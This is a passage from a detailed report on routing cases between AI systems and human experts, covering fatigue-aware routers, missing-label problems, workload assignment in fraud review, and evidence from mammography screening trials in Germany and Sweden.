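| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
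| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure. Both results could also be correct, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

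Pedersen and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a study at one centre from 2021 to 2023, found no decline in unaided detection either, although doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report better unaided work from doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill after AI use only in the Polish study.

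In all of these studies, the AI gave advice while a doctor examined every patient, so the studies cannot show what happens to people who stop seeing ordinary cases.

### Routers that allow for human change

Mou and colleagues let the estimate of human accuracy vary with time t. Without a cost for asking, the optimal rule becomes:

**refer when h(x, t) > a(x)**

The router contains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the person was right on the last referred case with a known outcome. The router refers fewer films to a radiologist as she tires during a shift, leaving more to the AI, and refers more to her after she has rested.

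Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern. When the researchers removed all feedback about recent answers, accuracy on photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. A simpler router with a separate setting for each position in the sequence did about as well. A hospital whose radiologists tire at predictable hours could therefore get much of the gain by routing cases according to a timetable. Feedback matters more when someone's accuracy drops at a time it is normally high.

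In this method, people's fatigue depends on the time, however many cases they have judged. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes fatigue depend on the number of cases referred to the person. As referred cases accumulate, the simulated person's performance improves, peaks and then declines with fatigue. Cases that the AI handles cause no fatigue.

Every referral then lowers the person's accuracy on later cases, and this loss is easy to overlook. Suppose that reading one more film lowers a radiologist's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on each of the next 50. Those losses add up to 5 points, so the router should refer that film only if she is at least 5 points more likely than the AI to get it right. In the optimal rule with an asking cost, c would be 5 points even if her time were free.

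Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, make the message part of the decision. For each case, their system chooses whether to refer it, what to show the person and how to combine her answer with the AI's. It learns from past records to predict the result of every such option, and picks the one with the lowest total:

total loss = expected harm from errors + c, if a person takes part

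The predictions of harm do not depend on c, so a hospital could raise c on a busy day and refer fewer films without retraining anything. Gao and colleagues also prove that the system's policy is at most 2ε worse than the best policy in a comparison set if the predicted losses are within ε of the true ones, both for its own policy and for every policy in the set. The bound is 2ε because the predictions can make the system's policy look ε better than it is and the best rival look ε worse. Choosing partly at random, which makes the training easier to check, adds a small extra term. To meet the proof's conditions, a hospital needs records in which every option had some chance of being used on every kind of case.

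The tests of these two methods use a mixture of real and simulated people.

| Test | Source of the human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, photographs | Simulated from three real workers' accuracy over time | 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a router that ignores time |
| Mou and colleagues, photographs | The same workers' real answers, 200 each | 0.8 to 3.8 points more accurate, though the smallest gain could be chance |
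| Mou and colleagues, tweets | Simulated | 0.9 to 1.4 points more accurate |
| Mou and colleagues, chest X-rays | Simulated radiologist | Ranks a patient with a finding above one without it 84% of the time, up from 79% |
| Gao and colleagues, spotting sarcasm | Simulator fitted to real responses | 1.4 points more accurate than the best fixed policy |
| Gao and colleagues, chest X-rays | Real answers from 159 radiologists | Average error about 0.025 lower than with AI advice on every film |
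| Gao and colleagues, house prices | Real first estimates, simulated revisions | Average error of 10.5%, down from 13.4% |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. Mou and colleagues based the simulated radiologist's fatigue on a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. In the house-price test, the system kept its whole advantage even when the penalty for involving people again was so high that it requested no revisions. It gained by choosing between the person's first estimate and two AI predictions, so the gain didn't depend on how people react to a message.

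The radiologist test matters most here because it uses real professionals' answers, from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Gao and colleagues scored each policy as 1 minus the average distance between the stated probability and the truth, using 65 X-rays they had kept out of training. For cloudy areas in the lung, their system scored 0.795, compared with 0.771 for giving radiologists AI advice on every film and 0.697 for the AI alone. For abnormalities of the heart and the space around it, the system involved radiologists on 79% of films but scored 0.768, the same as the AI alone.

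Even the real answers came from people who were not working under the new routers. A live system would also have to keep learning about its staff, and it gets their answers only on the cases it refers. If it stops sending films to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest referring an occasional case to find out. They also warn that employers could use a running record of each person's errors to monitor staff, and they want its use limited to routing.

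## The data, outcomes and staff that routing needs

A router that allows for fatigue needs a running record of each person's answers, but many organisations lack even the records that an ordinary router needs. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) criticise learning to defer on these grounds in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Their example is a team that looks for fraud among thousands of online purchases a day, where the AI decides most cases and human analysts review perhaps the hardest 5%.

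### Human answers on every case

Standard training needs the person's answer on every training case, and an answer from each person if there are several. The fraud team has no human answer for about 95% of purchases, and usually only one for the rest. Collecting more answers takes up analysts' time. If all ten analysts on a team reviewed every referred purchase, the team could review only a tenth as many.

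The gaps are also not random. Analysts saw the purchases that the AI found difficult, so their records are weak evidence of how they would do on the others. Leitão and colleagues conclude that an organisation that already refers its AI's least confident cases to analysts cannot use the resulting records to train a better router, or to retrain one as fraud changes. It could avoid this problem by also sending analysts a small random sample of all purchases, which would take some of their time.

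A model can fill in missing expert answers, as in Mozannar and Sontag's test on CIFAR-10H. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) generates artificial expert answers from only a few real ones per class. Routers trained this way performed better than both the AI and the expert in tests with simulated experts and with real radiologists' answers.

Mistakes in the artificial answers can carry over into the router. To reduce this problem, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) train the router and the models of the experts together in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*. Their program estimates each missing answer from a model of that expert, trains the router on the real and estimated answers, uses the result to improve the estimates, and repeats. The table shows the system's accuracy when they deleted expert answers from the training data. Each score is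 an average over all ways of splitting the work, from people deciding every case to the AI deciding every case.

| Expert answers missing | Photographs, 2 simulated experts | Tissue images, 2 real experts | Mouse bone images, 8 real experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 89.5 | 79.6 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| 50% | 72.1 | 90.0 | 83.7 |
| 70% | 71.2 | 88.4 | 83.1 |

With 70% of the answers missing, accuracy fell by about 4 points in the simulation and 1 point on the tissue images. Accuracy rose on the bone images, but this doesn't show that discarding answers generally helps. Some experts' accuracy differed between the training and test images, so the training answers were a poor guide to which experts to use. Nguyen and colleagues deleted answers at random, so the results may not hold for a fraud team that lacks answers on the easy cases.

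A newly hired analyst has no track record. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a router that adapts to an unfamiliar expert after seeing a small set of that person's answers. The training still requires many answers from other experts, but Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) reduce that number in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*. With 100 training answers from each of ten simulated experts, their system classified about 89% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the AI alone. A router trained on every expert's full set of answers did only slightly better than theirs. Half of the experts in the test were new to the router, which had 50 answers from each.

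That AI was deliberately weak, and each expert was perfect on eight of the ten classes. When the experts knew only two classes, the best versions of the system did 0.9 to 3.6 points worse than the AI alone. Ramgolam and colleagues also warn that inconsistent answers in the small starting set do disproportionate damage. A radiologist who catches a faint nodule on one film and misses a similar one on the next would be harder for the system to learn from than these simulated experts.

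*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of training a router. Conformal prediction gives each case a list of answers likely to include the right one. The method works with any model and any group of experts, so a change of staff does not require retraining.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Training a router also requires data on whether the person or the AI was right, but often the decision itself determines whether the outcome is observed. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases them. This is called the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it affects many other screening decisions.

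Suppose loan officers grant 600 of 1,000 applications, and 540 of the borrowers repay. Of the 400 rejected applicants, 240 would have repaid and 160 would have defaulted, but the bank does not know this. The officers were right on 540 + 160 = 700 applications, or 70%. If the bank's records count every rejected applicant as a bad risk, the officers appear to be right on 540 + 400 = 940, or 94%. A router trained on these records would greatly overestimate the officers' accuracy, and an AI trained on them would learn to copy the officers' rejections. A better AI that approved the 240 good applicants would be marked wrong on all of them.

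Leaving out the rejected applicants does not solve the problem. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a model trained only on observed outcomes makes a narrower prediction, which in this example is whether applicants will repay given that an officer already expected them to. The officers also approved everyone in that sample, so it provides no evidence of how well they choose whom to reject.

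*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) stresses that any method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a method that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a bank assigns loan applications to officers at random. A strict officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants, of whom 3 default, and a lenient one approves 80, of whom 9 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves, the extra 20 borrowers account for 6 defaults, a rate of 30%. The bank can then estimate the default rate for some of the applicants the strict officer rejects, but not for the 20 whom both officers reject.

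Agreement among experts can fill some of that gap. If nearly every officer would reject a certain kind of applicant, the bank can treat this as evidence that such applicants are bad risks. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested the idea in simulations where outcomes were known only for the cases that staff chose to pursue, as at a child-maltreatment hotline. The method gave the best predictions in every case except the one in which it is known to fail. But experts can also agree because they share a prejudice, which the AI would then learn.

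### Learning from rewards instead of right answers

Policy-learning methods ask which decision brings the best result, so they don't need a correct answer for every case. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) apply this to routing in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. For each past applicant, the bank needs a record of the known facts, the decision and the reward, such as the profit on the loan. The method then estimates what a new policy would have earned:

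estimated value = average of reward × (new policy's probability of the decision taken) / (officers' probability of that decision)

Suppose officers granted loans to 25 of 100 similar applicants and made an average profit of $40 on each loan, or $10 per applicant. To estimate the profit if the AI granted all 100 loans, each of the 25 past loans counts as four, which gives 25 × 40 × 4 / 100, or $40 per applicant. The router compares this with the officers' $10, less the cost of their time, and assigns such applicants to the AI. It is not imitating past decisions, since the officers rejected most of these applicants.

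The estimate is sound only if the records contain everything that influenced both the officers' decisions and the results. If the officers chose those 25 applicants because of something they learned in an interview, the other 75 would probably have been less profitable, and $40 is too high. This is a serious problem for routing, because a main reason to refer a case to a person is that people know things the AI doesn't. The more valuable that knowledge is, the more the method may overrate the AI.

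Officers also need to have tried each decision at least occasionally on every kind of applicant. If they never lent to one kind of applicant, no weighting of the data can show what such a loan would earn. For yes-or-no decisions, Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that the officers had good reason to avoid the untried decision and that it would have been worse. The AI then imitates the officers for those applicants.

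### Sharing cases among staff

The optimal rule sends each case to whoever is most likely to get it right. If one analyst is better than everyone else on every case, she gets all the work. The table gives an invented example with four fraud alerts and each judge's chance of being right.

| Alert | AI | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 65% |
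| 4 | 55% | 85% | 75% |

If analyst A had unlimited time, she would take all four alerts and get an average of 3.62 right. But suppose A has time for two and B for one. A simple router could go through the alerts in order and give each to the best judge still available. A would then take alerts 1 and 2, B alert 3 and the AI alert 4, for an average of 3.07 right. The best plan gives A alerts 3 and 4, B alert 1 and the AI alert 2, for an average of 3.56. A is more accurate on the first two alerts, but the others are nearly as good there, so she adds more on the last two.

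DeCCaF, which Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) present in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solves this problem for a whole batch of cases, such as a day's alerts. Most of the team work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. One model estimates the AI's chance of being right on each alert. A second does the same for the analysts, with the analyst's identity as one of its inputs, so each past alert needs an answer from only one analyst. A standard solver then sets x(i, j) to 1 if judge j gets alert i, and to 0 otherwise, so as to maximise:

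sum over all alerts and judges of x(i, j) × P(judge j is right on alert i)

Each alert must go to exactly one judge, and each judge can take only a set number of alerts. These limits apply only at the last step, so a manager can change them every morning without retraining anything. DeCCaF gives more weight in training to cases where a mistake does more harm.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, based on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and the AI divided these alerts about equally. In the main settings, a missed fraud counted as much as 17.5 false alarms. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

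| Who decides the alerts | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| AI alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| AI and analysts, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Older router, using the next-best judge when one is full | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across six settings that varied in costs and number of alerts, Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%. In the setting with fewer alerts and the lowest cost for false alarms, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment because its model could not predict which analysts would be right.

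Even random assignment cut the cost from 4.58 to 4.0 with fewer alerts and from 4.01 to 3.5 with more. Having analysts at all accounts for about half of DeCCaF's improvement over the AI alone in the first case and about 60% in the second. These shares depend on how good the researchers made the simulated analysts. The costs also leave out the analysts' pay. The test fixed the AI's share at about a tenth, so it cannot show how many alerts a bank should automate.

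Routing can also make good staff look bad. If the best analyst gets the hardest alerts, her recorded accuracy falls, and an employer who ranks analysts by accuracy would penalise her. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone randomly chosen cases. This would allow fair comparisons and supply data for retraining.

A manager might also want to share the work equally. Nguyen and colleagues mention a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. On the tissue images, equal workloads lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.7% with two experts and from 97.4% to 96.4% with three. When workloads didn't have to be equal, the best of the three experts handled 46% of all the images. Losing up to one percentage point of accuracy may be acceptable, especially since the comparison assumes that the busiest expert never tires.

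Penalties do not reliably control workload. Nguyen and colleagues tried to make an AI decide 20% of cases by penalising departures from that share in training. The AI decided no cases when the penalty had a weight of 1 and all of them when it had a weight of 50. They instead build the limit into the training itself, and *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) does the same.

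### Checking a router at its threshold

Once a router is running, a hospital needs to check whether referral helps. If it can also run the AI on the referred films, it can compare the AI's answers with the radiologists'. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) show that the radiologists' accuracy minus the AI's is the causal effect of referral on those films. This difference is h − a in the gain formula, so multiplying it by r gives the gain over the AI alone.

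In one test, a router referred about 20% of chest X-rays to people, who were 20.9 points more accurate on them than the AI. That is a gain of about 4.2 points over all the X-rays. On galaxy photographs, people did worse than the AI when the router referred more than 30% of the images, and not significantly better when it referred 10% or 20%.

Sometimes the answers from either the AI or people are missing. The AI's owner may refuse to disclose the answers the AI would have given on cases referred to people. A hospital may want to know what the AI has added to a service that people used to run alone, but have no human answers for the films the AI now decides.

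A hospital can estimate how much referral improves accuracy by comparing films on either side of the router's cut-off. The router scores each film for how much it needs a person, then sends films above the cut-off to radiologists and leaves the rest to the AI. Films just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60, and radiologists are right on 83% of films scoring between 0.60 and 0.62, while the AI is right on 78% of those between 0.58 and 0.60. Referral therefore raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points at the cut-off, and the hospital should consider lowering the cut-off to refer more films. In this method, which economists call regression discontinuity, an evaluator fits a line to the results on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump between them.

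The comparison is valid only if nothing else that affects accuracy changes abruptly at the cut-off. Evaluators can sometimes disprove this assumption but can never confirm it. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, so it would miss a fault on films where the AI is confidently wrong. It also assumes that referring one film has no effect on the results for others, which leaves out fatigue and loss of skill. The method needs many films close to the cut-off. On the four real datasets that Palomba and colleagues used, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A randomised trial would avoid several of these limits, but it may be too expensive or unethical.

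### Who gains from referral

A hospital that looks only at the average gain can miss differences between groups. In the chest X-ray test, referral raised accuracy on men's referred films by up to 26.2 points, while the gain for women was smaller and not statistically significant. This does not prove that there was no gain for women.

A router can even harm one group while overall accuracy rises. Suppose a hospital has 800 films from group A and 200 from group B, and the router refers 100 of group A's and 40 of group B's to radiologists. On group A's referred films, radiologists are right on 80 and the AI on 60. On group B's, radiologists are right on 22 and the AI on 26, perhaps because the radiologists have seen few such patients. If the router estimates human accuracy for both groups together, radiologists score 102 out of 140 and the AI 86, so it refers all 140 films, even though the AI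 is more accurate on group B's.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Refer films from both groups | 92.5% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| Refer films from group A only | 92.5% | 85.0% | 91.0% |

A rule that no group may do worse than under the AI alone would prevent this harm, and here it would also raise overall accuracy. To apply it, the hospital needs enough confirmed diagnoses from group B to estimate accuracy for that group separately.

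Madras and colleagues proposed a different constraint when they introduced learning to defer. They add a penalty to the training loss for differences in error rates between groups. In a simple form:

total loss = overall error rate + α × gap between the groups' error rates

Compared with the AI alone, referring only group A's films lowers the overall error rate by 2 points but widens the gap by 2.5. The AI alone therefore has the lower total loss if α is above 0.8, but choosing it would make group A worse off without helping group B. A penalty on the gap works better if the router can help the group that is behind, for example by sending its films to a radiologist who reads them well. Ignoring the gap is also risky, since Leitão and colleagues cite evidence that selective prediction can make existing disparities worse.

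### When cases, models and staff change

A router that passes all these checks can still go out of date. New kinds of case appear, staff join and leave, and fraudsters change their methods in response to the system. A new AI model also changes which cases people handle better than the AI. The organisation can run the new model on old cases, but it has human answers only for those that the old router referred to staff.

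One precaution is to send unfamiliar cases to people. Gao and colleagues identify them with a detector trained on past cases. This relies on people handling unfamiliar cases better than the AI does. The detector would miss a change that leaves the recorded facts looking normal, such as a new fraud that imitates ordinary purchases.

Online methods keep learning while the router is in use. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) assume that the router receives feedback only on whether the judge it chose was right. The available judges can change with every case, and each judge's accuracy can drift. To keep learning about judges it has stopped using, the router makes some choices at random. In the basic version, the share of random choices at case t is t^(−1/3), up to a maximum of one half, or 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth.

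Under some technical assumptions, Dang and colleagues prove that the total extra loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed rule of the same type, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The average extra loss per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but the bound on it falls only tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

In a test on 100,000 news stories in four categories, a variant of the router chose among three simulated experts whose specialities changed over time. It kept finding experts who were good at the stories it sent them, and its accuracy rose. The router makes some choices at random, and these include the AI's possible answers as well as the experts, so in a hospital some patients would receive a diagnosis picked at random. A hospital could limit the random choices to extra readings by radiologists, but the proof does not cover that version.

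### Routers in commercial use

Little of this evidence comes from routers that companies use. Leitão and colleagues say that fraud teams already send analysts the cases on which the AI is least confident, and that this simple routing brings substantial gains, but they give no figures for those gains. The published test of DeCCaF used artificial applications and simulated analysts.

Palomba and colleagues list a few practical applications of routing and related methods, including a system for scoring sleep stages, a pilot that uses a language model to help classify disorders, and a credit-scoring model that reports its uncertainty to the person making the decision. The list has no example from fraud review or content moderation, although one of the two cases they use to introduce their method is an online platform that refers some posts to human moderators.

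## What happened when medical screening tried routing

Medical screening programmes have tested these ideas on a much larger scale than fraud review or content moderation. German and Swedish programmes have used AI on the mammograms (breast X-rays) of more than 300,000 women. Researchers had already simulated routing on stored mammograms, so we can compare the simulated results with what programmes did in practice.

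### Two readers for every mammogram

European programmes normally use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany the two work independently, and if either suspects cancer, they discuss the mammogram with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. In Britain the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may settle disagreements. If the suspicion remains, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan.

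Double reading takes a lot of work for each cancer found. German radiologists find about six cancers per 1,000 women screened, which takes at least 2,000 readings, nearly all of normal films. They also miss some cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 70% to 72% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Most of the remaining cancers are *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

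In these studies, *sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the screening catches, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

### Routing on stored mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a router with two thresholds. Their AI, made by the German company Vara, gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1. The router clears mammograms that score below the lower threshold, marks those above the upper one as suspicious, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. They set the lower threshold so that about 97% of the cancers in a tuning set scored above it.

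The study used 1.2 million past examinations from eight German screening sites. The hardest test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites whose films were not used in training.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Routing | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but routing did better than either alone. The AI correctly cleared 63% of the films. With a lower threshold, it cleared 74%, and sensitivity was about the same as for a radiologist alone.

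The comparison was with one radiologist, although the programme uses two. The stored data included only cancers that double reading had found, so a radiologist's 87.2% is a share of those cancers, and the test could not show how the AI would do on cancers that both readers had missed.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a router from researchers at Google and DeepMind that deals with both problems. A hospital can add it to a finished AI model. CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case, and it never processes the mammogram itself.

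From these records, CoDoC estimates how well clinicians do at each score. Suppose the AI would clear a film with score z. Referring such films to clinicians catches some cancers but also causes some false alarms, so the router weighs one against the other:

gain from referring at z = λ × (share of all cancers that score z and that clinicians catch) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who score z and whom clinicians recall)

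The hospital chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the value of sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC refers the film to clinicians if the gain is positive. For films the AI would call suspicious, the calculation is reversed, because clinicians help by clearing healthy women and do harm by clearing women with cancer.

In an invented example, λ is 0.5. In one narrow band of scores, clinicians would catch 1% of all cancers and wrongly recall 0.3% of all healthy women. Weighting each figure by 0.5 gives a gain of 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 points, so those films go to clinicians. In a lower band the figures are 0.05% and 0.2%, so the gain is negative and the AI clears the films. In practice, the AI usually decides at very low and very high scores, and clinicians decide in between.

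Cancers are rare, so a hospital may have only a few dozen past cancer cases at the scores that matter, and many thresholds fit the past data equally well. CoDoC spreads each past case over neighbouring scores, which smooths the estimates and picks out one set of thresholds. This helped when there were few past cases, but with plenty of data, a simple search for the best thresholds did just as well.

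The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. Doctors had diagnosed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months, so the data included cancers that the readers had missed. Compared with double reading, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% at about the same sensitivity. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the reduction calculated from the two specificities is nearer 20%.

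They also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Dhaka, where X-rays determine who gets a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems, but not the two most accurate. To see whether a better router could have helped those two, the researchers trained one on the answers to the same cases they used to test it. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly beat the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a router.

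In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the CoDoC research "purely theoretical" and say that it used only historic data, so CoDoC was never used to make a decision about a patient.

### Germany: the AI tags films and radiologists decide

Vara's AI did go into live use, but without authority to make decisions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results of the PRAIM study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

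The software used the same two thresholds as the simulation but handled the films differently. Films that scored below the lower threshold were tagged "normal" in the radiologist's list. If a radiologist called a film above the upper threshold unsuspicious, a "safety net" raised an alert, showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Two radiologists still read every film, so the AI never closed a case by itself.

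Radiologists could choose for each film whether to use the AI software. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a difference of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

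The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the AI software to read films it had tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones, which made the two groups hard to compare. Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, and its lead in cancers detected was smaller, 6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks on their method, including one with a placebo in place of the AI, and the results held up. A randomised trial would still be better evidence. Several of the researchers, including Bunk, also worked for Vara.

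Much of the gain came from the safety net. It raised 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. They found 204 cancers among those women, 12% of all the cancers in the AI group, though the second radiologist may have caught some of these anyway. The earlier simulation could not have predicted a gain from catching cancers that both readers overlook, because its data contained no such cancers.

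The normal tag is the part relevant to routing. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 films tagged normal, or about one in 7,700. In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164, or about one in 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less watchful. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it could reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias. The same bias could also lead radiologists to miss a cancer. But the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists had chosen which films to read with the AI.

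The study did not measure how much work the AI saved. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on films tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest, but normal films are probably quicker to read even without AI, and nobody could time the readings in the comparison group.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened in a "fictitious" scenario where nobody read the films that the AI had tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer films to read. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged films, but its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than that of ordinary double reading, with 15% fewer recalls. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with tagged films, about 95 for each cancer they found.

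The saving is theoretical, since radiologists read all those films, although Vara's own article, *PRAIM*, says it "is not a theoretical efficiency gain". The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining films just as well. Without the tagged films, the rate of detected cancers among the rest would be about 16 per 1,000 instead of 6, which could make radiologists either more alert or quicker to raise false alarms. The calculation counts only cancers found at screening. The researchers left interval cancers to a follow-up two to three years later.

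### Sweden: one reader or two

The MASAI trial did use the AI's score to assign work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly allocated 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the design and early results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

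The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. If the AI failed to give a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. So at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the router only decided whether to add a second.

Radiologists could see the score as they read. For films that scored 8 or more, they also switched on marks at the end of the reading to show which areas the AI had flagged as suspicious.

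| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The last three rows come from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

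Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they show what screening missed. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18, which ruled out the increase of 20% or more that the researchers were testing for. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the margin also includes no change and a modest increase. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

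Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the AI brought the diagnosis forward. Some might never have harmed the woman. Twenty-three of the 76 were *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. The trial has not reported whether fewer women die.

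We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from routing, because the AI group differed from the other in three ways: most films had one reader, radiologists knew the risk score, and they saw the AI's marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring films and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. The effect of disease frequency on judgement was therefore part of the design in MASAI, though elsewhere it may be a side effect of routing.

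The trial's low number of false alarms depended on radiologists overruling the AI. The software flagged 655 films as highest risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the women. If the AI had made the decision, about 400 more women would have come back for tests, raising total recalls by more than a third. A few of those 400 may have had a cancer that the radiologists dismissed.

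MASAI took place in one region, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Swedish radiologists recall about 2% of women, roughly half the German rate, so the balance between cancers detected and false alarms may differ elsewhere.

### Systems that close cases alone

AI systems do make final decisions in two other kinds of medical imaging. The better-known one screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software gives one of two results: see an eye specialist, or come back in a year. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the software gives no result. No doctor has to look at the photographs.

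The authorisation covers only adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it requires the clinic to use a particular camera. It excludes pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly, and patients with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision.

The trial behind this decision ran at ten American primary-care sites, led by Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company. Of the 819 patients whose results the researchers could analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software caught 173 of them, or 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 90%. Of the 581 patients it cleared, 25 had more than mild retinopathy, or about one in 23.

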